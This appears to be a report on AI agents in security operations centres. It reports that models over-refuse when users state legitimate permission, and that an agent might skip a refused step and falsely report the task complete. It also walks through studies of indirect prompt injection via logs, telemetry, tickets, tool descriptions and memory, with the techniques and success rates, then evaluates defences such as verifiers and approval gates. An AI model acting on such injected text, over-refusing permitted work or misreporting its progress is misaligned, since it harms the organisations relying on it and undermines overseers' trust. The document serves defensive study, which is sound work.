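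The models refused more often when students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive role or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. But when the researchers removed these mentions from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such statements as suspect because attackers make them too. This could be a problem for security agents, whose standing instructions often include a statement that they have authority to investigate attacks.

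A student who gets a refusal can reword the request or do the work by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that the task is complete, leaving the system exposed. A SOC can guard against this by treating every refusal as a failed step that alerts a person. It can also keep ordinary playbooks as a backup, since they can disable an account without a language model. For investigation, switching to a self-hosted model may lose little accuracy, since GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the model Hugging Face used, came close to the best detection score in SecRespond.

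## Manipulation through logs, alerts and other data the agent reads

An attacker can cause an agent to make mistakes by writing text that the agent will later read. In indirect prompt injection, that text contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. This is possible because a model processes trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same context, as the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains, and nothing reliably separates the two.

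### Attackers write part of the evidence

A security agent reads hostile text every day, while an office assistant may rarely see any. When someone tries to break into a website, the server logs the page they requested, the username they typed and the text their browser sent to identify itself. The attacker chose all three, but the SOC can't simply discard these fields because they often contain the clearest signs of the attack.

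Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that an attacker needs no password and no access to the company's network. A single request can contain both the attack and the text meant to mislead the model, and the server will log it automatically.

Some defences make it easier to manipulate an agent through the logs it reads. A decoy is a fake resource, such as a storage folder that no employee has a reason to open, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, warn that an intruder who can save files in a decoy controls the file names that appear in its logs. An agent investigating the decoy's alerts would then read those names.

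*ALIBI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing instructions meant to mislead language-model analysts. The attempt failed because the instructions were crude enough for a model to recognise and refuse.

An attacker might want to hide an attack, provoke a harmful response against a healthy system or extract sensitive data. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour also lists false leads that waste an investigation and text that stops the agent from reaching any conclusion, both of which would help hide an attack.

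### Hiding an attack

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang measured how often text in a log could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model either classified a log, summarised it or recommended a response. In each malicious log, the researchers added one of four kinds of text to a field that an outsider could control:

- **Override commands** told the model to disregard its instructions.
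- **False claims of authority** appeared to come from the SOC's own staff.
- **Fake structure** imitated the formatting or notes of a trusted system.
- **Disguised commands** looked like encoded text.

They tested each combination of text and task without defences and with three different ones. The first defence labelled every field and told the model that its contents were untrusted. The second added a keyword filter to the labels, and the third combined the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers. This made 48 conditions, each with 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The table shows how often the added text succeeded without defences and with the third defence, under which it succeeded least often on average.

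| Added text | Attack classed as harmless | Summary misled | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override commands | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claims of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Fake structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised commands | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Override commands never made the model class a malicious log as harmless, with or without defences. The model could therefore recognise the attacks in the logs, so the 68% success rate for false claims of authority was due to manipulation rather than an inability to read logs.

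Summaries were the weakest point. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as misled if it accepted the false text, left out the attack or played it down. With fake structure and no defences, 96% of summaries were misled, but none of those explicitly labelled the event harmless. Software that looks only for wrong labels would have missed all of them. The judge in Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow might also miss such errors, because it relies on a summary.

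Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with labelled fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages overstate how well the defences work because they include the disguised commands, which never worked, whereas a competent attacker would use whatever works best. Against fixed answers, the most effective kind of text succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

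The defence with the best average was not the best for every task. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of classifications with labelled fields alone, but in 33% with fixed answers, a gap too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest, but did not test, that restricting the answer can't help once the false claim has affected how the model weighs the evidence.

The study tested one model on synthetic logs. The model had no tools, and the attacker couldn't revise the text after a failure. Results of this kind also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research that predicted override commands would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but in the actual test they succeeded in none.

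*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models in November and let the attacker revise the text. Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite triaged alerts from a simulated company. Each model could close an alert or leave it for an analyst, and was told to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed strings that resembled instructions made Flash-Lite close one case and Gemini 4 none.

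Another model then played an attacker, writing a cover story that gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity. It learned only whether the alert had been closed, and could then try again. Without any manipulation, Flash-Lite had closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks. Cover stories made it close 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed the alerts for 4 of 28 attacks without manipulation, and 17% of the rest after one cover story. Three more attempts did not increase that share.

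A real attacker usually can't see a SOC's verdicts, so the 56% figure may be too pessimistic. But the first attempts, which used no feedback, still succeeded about a fifth of the time. Canale also used a small model as the attacker, and a skilled person might write better stories. On the other hand, Gemini 4 ran at a low reasoning setting, and 17% of 24 attacks is only four cases.

Attacks that raise several alerts are harder to hide. Canale repeated the test on a complete detection system, in which the model could close only lower-risk alerts. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but both had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. For example, an intruder can choose a username but can't change the file store's count of files transferred out of the organization.

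### Provoking a harmful response

An attacker may want an agent that can isolate computers to isolate the wrong one, such as the payroll server, so that the company disrupts its own operations. *OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tested this risk with simulated incidents that continued while the agent worked. The attacker began with a phishing email and moved towards stealing data. The agent could read logs, alerts and emails, and it could isolate a computer, block a website or reset a user's account. Every incident included text meant to manipulate the agent.

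Each model handled 40 incidents. The table gives the share of incidents in which it took any containment action, took at least one wrong one, or acted on the manipulative text:

| Model | Any action | Wrong action | Acted on obvious text | Acted on text that fitted the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 7% | 15% |
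| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0% | 20% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, largely because it acted less often. It took a wrong action in 72% of the incidents where it acted, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek 3.2.

Most of the wrong actions were probably ordinary overreaction, since the models acted on manipulative text much less often than they made mistakes. Barnes had no incidents without such text for comparison, so the exact share due to overreaction is unknown. Overreaction still helps an attacker, because an agent that acts before checking is easy to manipulate. Depending on the model, agents looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of containment actions.

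An attacker can also trick an agent into weakening a system it is trying to repair. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied agents that diagnose and fix faults in online services. Using only a service's public interface, the researchers planted false diagnoses in its telemetry. Each included a recommended repair that was plausible but would have made the service less secure, such as returning a program to an older version with known weaknesses.

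Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three services, two agent designs and two models. The agent proposed the harmful repair in about 90% of trials. GPT-4o did so 96% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 84%. They also tried ten standard prompt injections on the easiest combination, and none succeeded. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised that someone had tampered with the telemetry. False explanations therefore misled the agents but direct orders didn't, as in Canale's test a year later.

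The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing by looking up accurate details, such as the exact version of the server's software, and adding them to their reports. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct, which could make the harmful repair easier to approve. Pasquini and colleagues expect the same attacks to work on AI in SOCs, which reads similar telemetry, but they didn't test this.

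*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that can change a network's configuration. An agent received a task, such as investigating a blocked connection, together with a ticket, log or chat message that might contain manipulative text. It then chose one of six simulated tools. Some of the text obviously instructed the agent to bypass the rules. More plausible text included false approvals, false emergencies and false advice from a supplier.

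The tests covered 80 attack scenarios on each of three small, older models, for 240 attack runs. The table shows how often the agent's final action was unsafe under each defence:

| Defence | Obvious text | Plausible text | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13% | 38% | 26% |
| Warning repeated after the data | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Data marked as untrusted | 8% | 28% | 18% |
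| Second check by the same model, without the data | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plausible text was more dangerous under every defence that relied on a model's judgement. The average also combines very different results for individual models. With the data marked as untrusted, Llama 3.1 8B took an unsafe action in 1% of attacks and Qwen2.5 7B in 49%. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore offer little protection with another.

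The ban was safer, but it also blocked all 30 attempts to make a properly approved change, so it was useless for real work. The check against approval records allowed all 30. It was ordinary software that compared the proposed change with the device, settings and time recorded in an approval system. This design nearly guaranteed its perfect score, because the attacker could write a false approval in a ticket but couldn't edit the approval system. The check would fail if the records were wrong or an attacker had altered them.

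Shayoni and colleagues looked only at the first tool an agent chose. In a real investigation, an agent might first run a harmless search and then read manipulative text in the results.

### Extracting sensitive data

An agent that can't change anything can still leak information. In 12 of the NetInjectBench attack runs, the attack text instructed the agent to retrieve a map of the company's internal network. Without defences, the agent did so in all 12. A warning in the prompt prevented only one retrieval, and the ban on configuration changes prevented none. The sample is tiny, but the ban's weakness doesn't depend on sample size, because reading a map doesn't change any configuration.

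An attacker gets the map only if the agent, after retrieving it, also puts it somewhere the attacker can see, such as an email, a ticket or a shared folder. Agents seem to be more careful with some of these channels than others. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared workplaces and found that they often refused to send secrets by email or through an outside link, but were much more willing to put the same information in a shared folder or calendar entry, even when an unauthorised colleague could read it.

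This makes malicious insiders and stolen employee accounts a particular concern for a SOC. An agent might refuse to email a list of unpatched servers to a stranger but attach it to a ticket that many employees can open. The SOC can reduce this risk by restricting where the agent can write as well as what it can read.

### How much the choice of model matters

The strongest models now resist most injected instructions, but models differ widely. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models cloud logs to read and tools to fix the problems they found. In April, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the commands that Shah had planted in the logs, while Llama 3.3 70B ran 86%. When Shah told the models not to carry out fixes, most ran none of the planted commands, but Llama still ran 30%. It could do so because the instruction did not remove its access to the tools.

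Tests outside security show a similar spread. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), 8% of attacks succeeded against undefended Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.1 followed nearly every injected instruction. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra.

A newer or larger model isn't necessarily more resistant to these attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in October and found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to use its tools. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* warns that such an agent looks secure because it can't carry out any instructions, including the attacker's.

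A model's good score against injected instructions may not predict how well it resists false explanations. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 resisted every fixed string but accepted some of the false explanations. A SOC comparing models should therefore test both, using the kinds of logs it handles.

### Threat feeds, tool descriptions and memory

Attackers can also reach an agent through sources that look more trustworthy than a log. Many SOCs subscribe to threat-intelligence feeds, which list and describe suspicious addresses and files, and outsiders contribute to some of these feeds. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* that manipulative text in such a description can have no effect until an unrelated alert leads the system to look up that entry. By then, the connection to the attacker may be hard to trace.

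Tool descriptions can also be used to manipulate an agent. An MCP server describes its tools in text that the model reads, so a dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, could include instructions there. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their defence for telemetry wouldn't stop a malicious tool.

Some agents also save notes from one case for use in the next. If manipulative text leads an agent to record that a certain server's alerts are harmless, the agent may dismiss later alerts from that server without seeing the text again. Deleting the original log wouldn't correct the note. Gazani and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

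### Labelling data as untrusted

The simplest defence is to mark where outside data begins and ends, and to tell the model not to follow instructions inside that data. This takes little effort, and it cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15% in Pandey and Bhujang's classifications and the rate of unsafe actions from 82.5% to 18% in NetInjectBench, but two problems remain.

A label is itself only text, so it can't force the model to treat the data differently. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, fake structure still misled 75% of summaries when every field had a label, probably because it imitated the kind of boundary the labels were meant to create.

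The other problem would remain even if a model obeyed the label perfectly. An investigator has to draw conclusions from the data, and a cover story puts a false claim in that data, for instance that a suspicious program belongs to approved maintenance. The claim contains no instruction for the model to ignore, so, as Canale puts it, treating every field as data "does not stop content that is data".

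Filters have trouble with plausible text for the same reason. Gazani and colleagues put manipulative text in 20 alerts, and a rule-based filter caught three of them. A separate model-based check caught 18. But in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a model that judged each tool call stopped no additional attacks and raised the refusal rate for legitimate calls to 11.5%.

Where the agent doesn't need the attacker's text, removing it works better. Pasquini and colleagues built software that swaps any text an outsider could have written for a neutral label, such as "User 12", before the agent sees the telemetry. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 300 errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

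Replacing outside fields with placeholders such as "Address 16" suits IT operations, because text supplied by a visitor rarely explains why a server is slow. In security work, the address a visitor requests may contain the attack, and an agent that sees only the placeholder can't recognise it. A security operations centre (SOC) could still replace usernames in many cases, but replacing every outside field would hide some of the evidence it is looking for.

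Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating log fields by who supplies their contents. The cloud provider records the time of an event, the credential used and the network address it came from. The visitor supplies file names and the text that identifies the browser. Only the provider's fields would decide which events belong together, and the model would receive the visitor's text shortened and clearly marked. Their prototype groups events this way but doesn't yet include the other protections.

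The same separation could help with cover stories. If the agent reads in a log that some activity was approved maintenance, it can look for the approval in a system that outsiders can't edit. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields behind any verdict of "harmless". A SOC could then send an alert to an analyst whenever every cited field contains text that the suspected attacker could have written.

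## Automatic checks between a proposal and a live change

Labels and warnings in a prompt make manipulation less likely but can't rule it out, and they do little about ordinary mistakes. A company can limit the damage from both by treating the model's output as a request and using separate software to approve or reject it. The usual tool is a deterministic verifier, rule-based software that always gives the same result for the same input. It checks the proposed action against its rules without interpreting the logs or the model's reasons, so a false explanation in a log can't exempt an action from those rules.

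### Why a separate program decides

The idea is much older than language models. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces it to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which described a small component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource.

Four automatic checks were tested in November on agents that could read files, emails and web pages and then send messages, delete files or change equipment settings. The data contained hidden instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. The loosest check was a list of permitted tools. Two others also examined the arguments, which are the details of a request, such as an email's recipient. The strictest allowed only what the user's task required, so an agent asked to email a report to one colleague could not email anyone else.

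The table shows how many of 33 working attack variants each check would let through, and how often attacks succeeded against two small open models:

| Check | Variants let through (of 33) | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Basic argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
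| Only what the task requires | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The list of tools achieved little, because an attack can use a tool that the agent needs. The basic and stricter argument checks performed almost identically in the tests on the two models, which used attacks with fixed wording, but the stricter check stopped far more of the attack variants. A company that tests its checks only with standard attacks could therefore miss gaps that a persistent attacker would find.

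The strictest check's permissions matched the specification that the researchers used to score the attacks, so its score overstates how well it would work in practice. A real company has to work out those permissions itself and will get some wrong. Every attack that passed this check came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one.

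A defence that combined labelled data with a model-based filter did even better on the larger model, where none of the 156 attacks succeeded, but 10% of those on the smaller model did. Because this defence relies on models, it must be retested whenever the model changes. With a verifier, changing the model can affect how often an agent attempts something harmful, but not which actions it can carry out.

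The strictest check also caught mistakes that no attacker had caused. Without any check, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary runs and completed half of its tasks. With the check, it took none and completed 71%.

### A closed list of actions

An agent that responds to attacks needs only a few kinds of action, so a company can list them all in advance. With a closed action list, the agent may choose only from a fixed set of permitted actions and cannot issue free-form commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose list has six actions: block a network address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, and run a script from a prepared template.

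Suppose an attacker is guessing passwords. The model returns the entry for blocking an address, together with the attacker's address, and ordinary software does the rest:

1. It confirms that the entry is on the list.
2. It checks the argument against a pattern, so a request to block an address must contain a properly formed address and nothing else.
3. It inserts the address into a prepared command for Windows, Linux or macOS. It then scans the finished command for unapproved programs and for characters that could add a second command.

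Text planted in a log may still influence which action and target the model picks, but it can't make the model run a command the attacker wrote. The software also caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action against the same target. These limits can keep a burst of false alerts from leading the agent to disable hundreds of accounts.

Koutidis and colleagues tried the system on three simulated attacks, with Phi-4, a small open model, as the analyst:

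| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Right action and target |
| Remote control of a machine | 14 | 1 order to stop a program | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Wrong action |

In the remote-control attack, the model took its target from the wrong field of the alert instead of using the number that identified the malicious program. The argument check would have rejected this request because the target didn't have the right form. But the check looks only at form, so if the model had supplied the number of a healthy program, the request would have passed and the software would have stopped that program.

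Nothing in the system would have caught the error in the third attack. Someone was using a real employee's account, so the model should have proposed disabling it. Instead, it proposed blocking the attacker's address, the most prominent detail in the log. The attacker could then sign in from another address, as could the person who stole the accountant's password in the earlier example. Koutidis and colleagues count this failure as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. That seems generous, because the attack would have continued, and the list also includes deleting files and disabling users, so a similar error could do real damage.

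All 41 proposed actions waited for manual approval and none ran. The exercise therefore showed what the model would propose, but not whether the commands would have worked on live machines.

The same system has a filter that screens what the model reads and writes. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 log entries with adversarial text and 1,000 harmless ones. Phi-4 recognised 25.0% of the adversarial entries alone and 94.5% with the filter, which wrongly blocked one harmless entry (0.1%). The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because an entry that passes the filter requires three model calls in a row. That delay matters little when alerts wait many minutes for an analyst, but it would be far too long for a check on every employee's sign-in.

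Versions of the filter that used less computation lost accuracy or saved little time. A small model that decided which entries needed the full filter cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58%. Pattern-matching software caught all 50 entries whose text was disguised, such as by encoding, without calling a model. It could not recognise undisguised text, so it raised the combined detection rate only to 95.0%.

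The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well the filter would protect a SOC. Koutidis and colleagues took their adversarial text from general collections of harmful requests and placed it in log entries. They did not test the plausible cover stories that misled Gemini 4 and other models in Canale's experiments. The filter also relies on a language model's judgement, so it makes manipulation less likely but does not rule it out. In this design, only the closed list and the checks on each command set a firm limit on what the agent can do.

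### Checking a whole response plan

A check on single commands can't tell whether a plan leaves out an essential step or takes steps in a harmful order. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, built a verifier for complete plans and tested it in May on 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's SOC. The models could propose five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine to working order. Four rules applied:

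| Rule | What the verifier does if a plan breaks it |
|---|---|
| Isolate a machine if its logs clearly show an attacker controlling it remotely | Adds the missing step |
| Collect evidence before restoring a machine | Adds evidence collection before the restoration |
| Get approval before restoring a machine | Removes the restoration |
| Get approval before isolating a machine | Removes the isolation |

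Barbieri and colleagues give the example of a plan with one step, restoring a compromised machine. Restoration can destroy the traces that would show how the attacker got in. The verifier therefore adds evidence collection before it and records that the plan broke the rule that evidence must be collected first. It then finds no approval for the restoration, so it removes that step and records this too. The finished plan contains only evidence collection. An alternative setting keeps the restoration but marks it for a person to decide.

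The researchers also tested whether a model would follow the rules if the prompt simply stated them. Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules in its prompt and once without them. The table shows the share of plans that broke at least one rule before the verifier changed anything:

| Model | Without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
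| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made Claude far worse and GPT-5.2 slightly better. Chance doesn't explain Claude's result, since the rate stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% when the researchers repeated the test three times. They don't offer a cause, but two of the four rules mention restoring a machine, which might have led Claude to suggest it more often. A company can't assume that a model will follow a policy just because it is in the prompt.

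Across 800 plans, the verifier removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). No plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident. No violations remained, but this was almost certain because the verifier applied the same rules that the researchers used for scoring.

The violation rates also overstate how reckless the models were. None of the five actions was a request for approval, so a model whose analysis favoured restoring a machine could comply only by leaving that step out. An analyst might have found the suggestion useful and then sought approval. The human plans broke no rules, but the method favoured the humans because the researchers had no approval logs and inferred approval from the tasks that analysts had recorded.

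The verifier never had to apply the rules on mandatory steps and order in the 200 incidents. Barbieri and colleagues showed separately that it can apply such rules, using a larger set of 18, but the evidence from real incidents covers only approvals.

### Testing a change on a copy of the network

Closed lists suit response actions better than policy changes, because a firewall rule can combine addresses, services and directions in too many ways to list. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a compromise in which a model translates an administrator's plain-English request into a format with fixed fields but can't apply changes itself. Ordinary software checks the fields, converts them into rules for each make of firewall and tests which systems could reach one another.

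A rule can pass all these checks and still fail to stop an attack. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested each change against the attack it was meant to stop. The researchers built three emulated networks, virtual copies that run the real software of commercial firewalls and routers. They ran a scripted attack, such as ransomware or data theft, and gave a report of what the attacker had done to a team of agents using GPT-5.4 mini. One agent suggested a defence, another wrote the commands and a third reviewed them. The researchers then replayed the same attack. A change counted as a success if fewer of the attacker's steps worked and the compromised computer could still reach another machine on the network and a website.

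The team succeeded in 46.7% of its attempts, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools and 38.6% for a team that didn't act on the reviewer's comments. This comparison supports dividing the work, and neither Eilertsen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues made one like it. But the full team cost five times as much per attempt, so a single agent with the same budget might have narrowed the gap.

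Success depended heavily on the type of change:

| Change | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting which programs a user can run | 39 | 82.1% |
| Tightening permissions and sign-in settings on a computer | 341 | 63.3% |
| Separating parts of the network | 19 | 15.8% |
| Filtering traffic at a firewall | 139 | 5.8% |

Most of the firewall rules used correct syntax and followed standard practice, but many were placed where the attack traffic never passed, or after a rule that had already let it through. The reviewing agent couldn't detect these problems from a rule's text, and only replaying the attack revealed them. Without the replay, a company could have installed an ineffective rule and believed it was protected.

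Replay could also show whether new changes interfered with earlier ones. Frydman and colleagues kept each successful change in place when adding the next. If the attack then got further than before, or the computer lost its connection, software returned the network to its last accepted state. By the fourth accepted change, the share of attack steps that succeeded had fallen by about 52 percentage points.

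About 12% of the full team's changes broke one of the two connections. Changes that passed might still have disrupted something else, such as payroll, because the connection checks tested only those two connections. The attacker was scripted and never adapted, whereas a person who found one program blocked might use another that does the same job. A company also needs an accurate copy of its network, which many don't have and which goes out of date as the real network changes.

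A copy is also useful for testing response actions. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a system in which a small model tries each step on a replica of a five-server network, and a planner discards any command that fails there. In August, the system recovered the network from about 90% of simulated attacks, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models each recovered it from less than 75%.

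That comparison favours the small model, because the researchers scored every system on the replica where the small model had rehearsed. A real network would differ from its replica, and some of the commands could fail as a result. The reported recovery times also exclude planning and rehearsal, which matters when an attacker may reach a second machine within half an hour.

A replica can also reveal that an action would cause harm even if it worked as intended. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC design that simulates each containment step before running it, to predict knock-on failures. If the agent proposed isolating the only server that translates website names into network addresses, the simulation should show other machines losing their connections.

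### Trial modes and gradual rollout

No test copy of a network includes every employee and every quirk of the real one, so some problems appear only on the live network. A trial mode, like Microsoft's report-only mode for sign-in policies, can reveal many of them before a rule takes effect. A security operations center could likewise run a new detection rule for a week without sending its alerts to analysts.

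Trial modes suit lasting changes, which can usually wait a few days, but not emergency responses. A record of what isolating a machine would have done is of little use while ransomware is spreading.

A gradual rollout then applies the change to a few people or machines at a time. Microsoft's five-phase rollout keeps the original policy in report-only mode for everyone and enforces a copy for the first group. Administrators can see how the policy affects that group while still collecting data on the people it would affect next. Microsoft's agent also considers how active groups are when choosing them, since a group that rarely signs in would reveal few problems.

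On 5 December 2025, a change that skipped these steps caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Its engineers were strengthening a web firewall against a newly disclosed flaw. While releasing the main change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

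People, not an agent, made the change that caused the outage. They were following an established procedure, and the change looked harmless. A company would run the same risk if it let an agent decide which changes are minor enough to skip a gradual rollout.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases settings in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if problems appear. If a server can't read a new configuration, it now keeps the old one where possible. If there is no usable old version, the server either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for that service. Neither choice is always right for a security control, because letting traffic through may admit an attack and blocking it may stop the business from operating.

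The same dilemma arises if the verifier fails. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends blocking the agent's actions when the rule-checking software fails. This prevents an unchecked change but could also stop the agent from isolating an infected machine, which is another reason to keep ordinary playbooks as a backup.

Automatic rollback triggered by errors would miss rules that permit too much, as would Microsoft's 10% stop. To catch such rules, a company would have to replay attacks, as Frydman and colleagues did on their emulated networks.

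### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A verifier can check that an action is on the list of permitted actions, has a properly formed target and comes with any required approval, but it usually can't check whether the action is the right response to the evidence. The model that blocked an address instead of disabling a stolen account took a permitted action, as did the agent that wrote a false status report. In a SOC, an agent with permission to close cases could do similar harm with a valid request that closes a real attack as a false alarm.

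A company can add rules only for mistakes it anticipates. For example, it could require any plan for a misused account either to disable the account or to go to an analyst. In Barbieri and colleagues' test, 515 of the 800 plans left out a reset of administrators' passwords that the human analysts had performed. The verifier added none of these resets because no rule required them.

Several acceptable actions can also add up to a harmful one. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* gives the example of an agent that weakens a system's configuration little by little. Excluding one employee from a strict sign-in policy may be reasonable, but an agent that excludes one every day will have exempted 250 people after a working year. A verifier that judges each request separately would approve them all. It could instead keep a record of exclusions and refuse new ones above a fixed total. Such a limit is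 easy to enforce, but detecting subtler patterns may require statistical or AI-based methods, which bring back some of the uncertainty the verifier was supposed to remove.

### Keeping the rules current

Fixed rules become wrong as a company changes. The outdated inventory in the earlier payroll example would mislead a verifier as well as an agent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated how missing rules affect a system attacked by a fully compromised model. The worst harm in each run, scored from 0 to 10, averaged 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that a few missing rules can more than double the harm.

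Even a set of four rules needs maintenance. When Barbieri and colleagues audited the incidents, they found that their rules didn't require approval for isolating a machine, and they added the requirement after a manual review. The new rule may conflict with the one that makes isolation mandatory when an attacker controls a machine remotely. As described, the verifier adds mandatory steps first and removes unapproved actions last, so it would apparently add the isolation step and then delete it. None of the 200 incidents triggered the mandatory rule, so the test couldn't show whether the two rules conflict.

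Much of a company's policy exists only in prose, and someone has to translate it into rules that software can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a verifier's guarantees hold only if the policy it receives is correct. A written policy might say that staff should avoid disrupting critical systems during business hours. To enforce that, the company has to specify exactly which systems are critical, define disruption and decide which country's business hours apply.

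Language models can draft these rules, but a faulty translation would give the verifier the wrong instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns written instructions into enforceable rules. It reports that in field testing, rules that were too narrow blocked so much legitimate work that developers could end up switching the protections off entirely. A SOC can check for this before enforcing new rules by running the verifier in a trial mode and counting how many properly approved actions it would have blocked.

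## Deciding which actions need human approval

Rule-based software can hold an agent's action at an approval gate until a person approves it, but the company has to decide which actions need a gate. Too few gates let the agent's mistakes reach live systems unchecked, while too many slow the response to real attacks and lead people to start approving requests without reading them.

### Levels of autonomy

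Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and match the level to the complexity and risk of each task. For an agent that can change controls, the main difference between levels is when a person gets involved. Here is one way to divide them, using the accountant's stolen password:

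| Level | What happens to the accountant's account |
|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent recommends disabling the account, and an analyst does it |
| Approval first | The agent prepares the command, which runs when an analyst approves it |
| Time to object | The agent disables the account after five minutes unless an analyst stops it |
| Review afterwards | The agent disables the account at once, and an analyst checks the decision later |
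| No review | The agent disables the account, and nobody checks unless someone complains |

A single level of human oversight rarely suits everything an agent does, because the right level depends on how much harm a mistaken action would cause, how easily someone could undo it, and how likely it is that the suspected attack is real. If an agent ends an accountant's session by mistake, the accountant can sign in again in a minute, so the agent could do this on weak evidence without asking. Isolating the server that handles everyone's sign-ins could stop the whole company from working, so the agent would need much better evidence or a person's approval.

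*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a risk ranking of twelve classes of action for agents in banks. It classes reading records as having no side effects and blocking a payment card as partially reversible. It places changing access permissions second-highest, as "irreversible and risk-amplifying". An administrator can usually restore the old permissions but cannot undo what someone did with the new ones. By type of action alone, a read-only agent that works entirely on its own ranks as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

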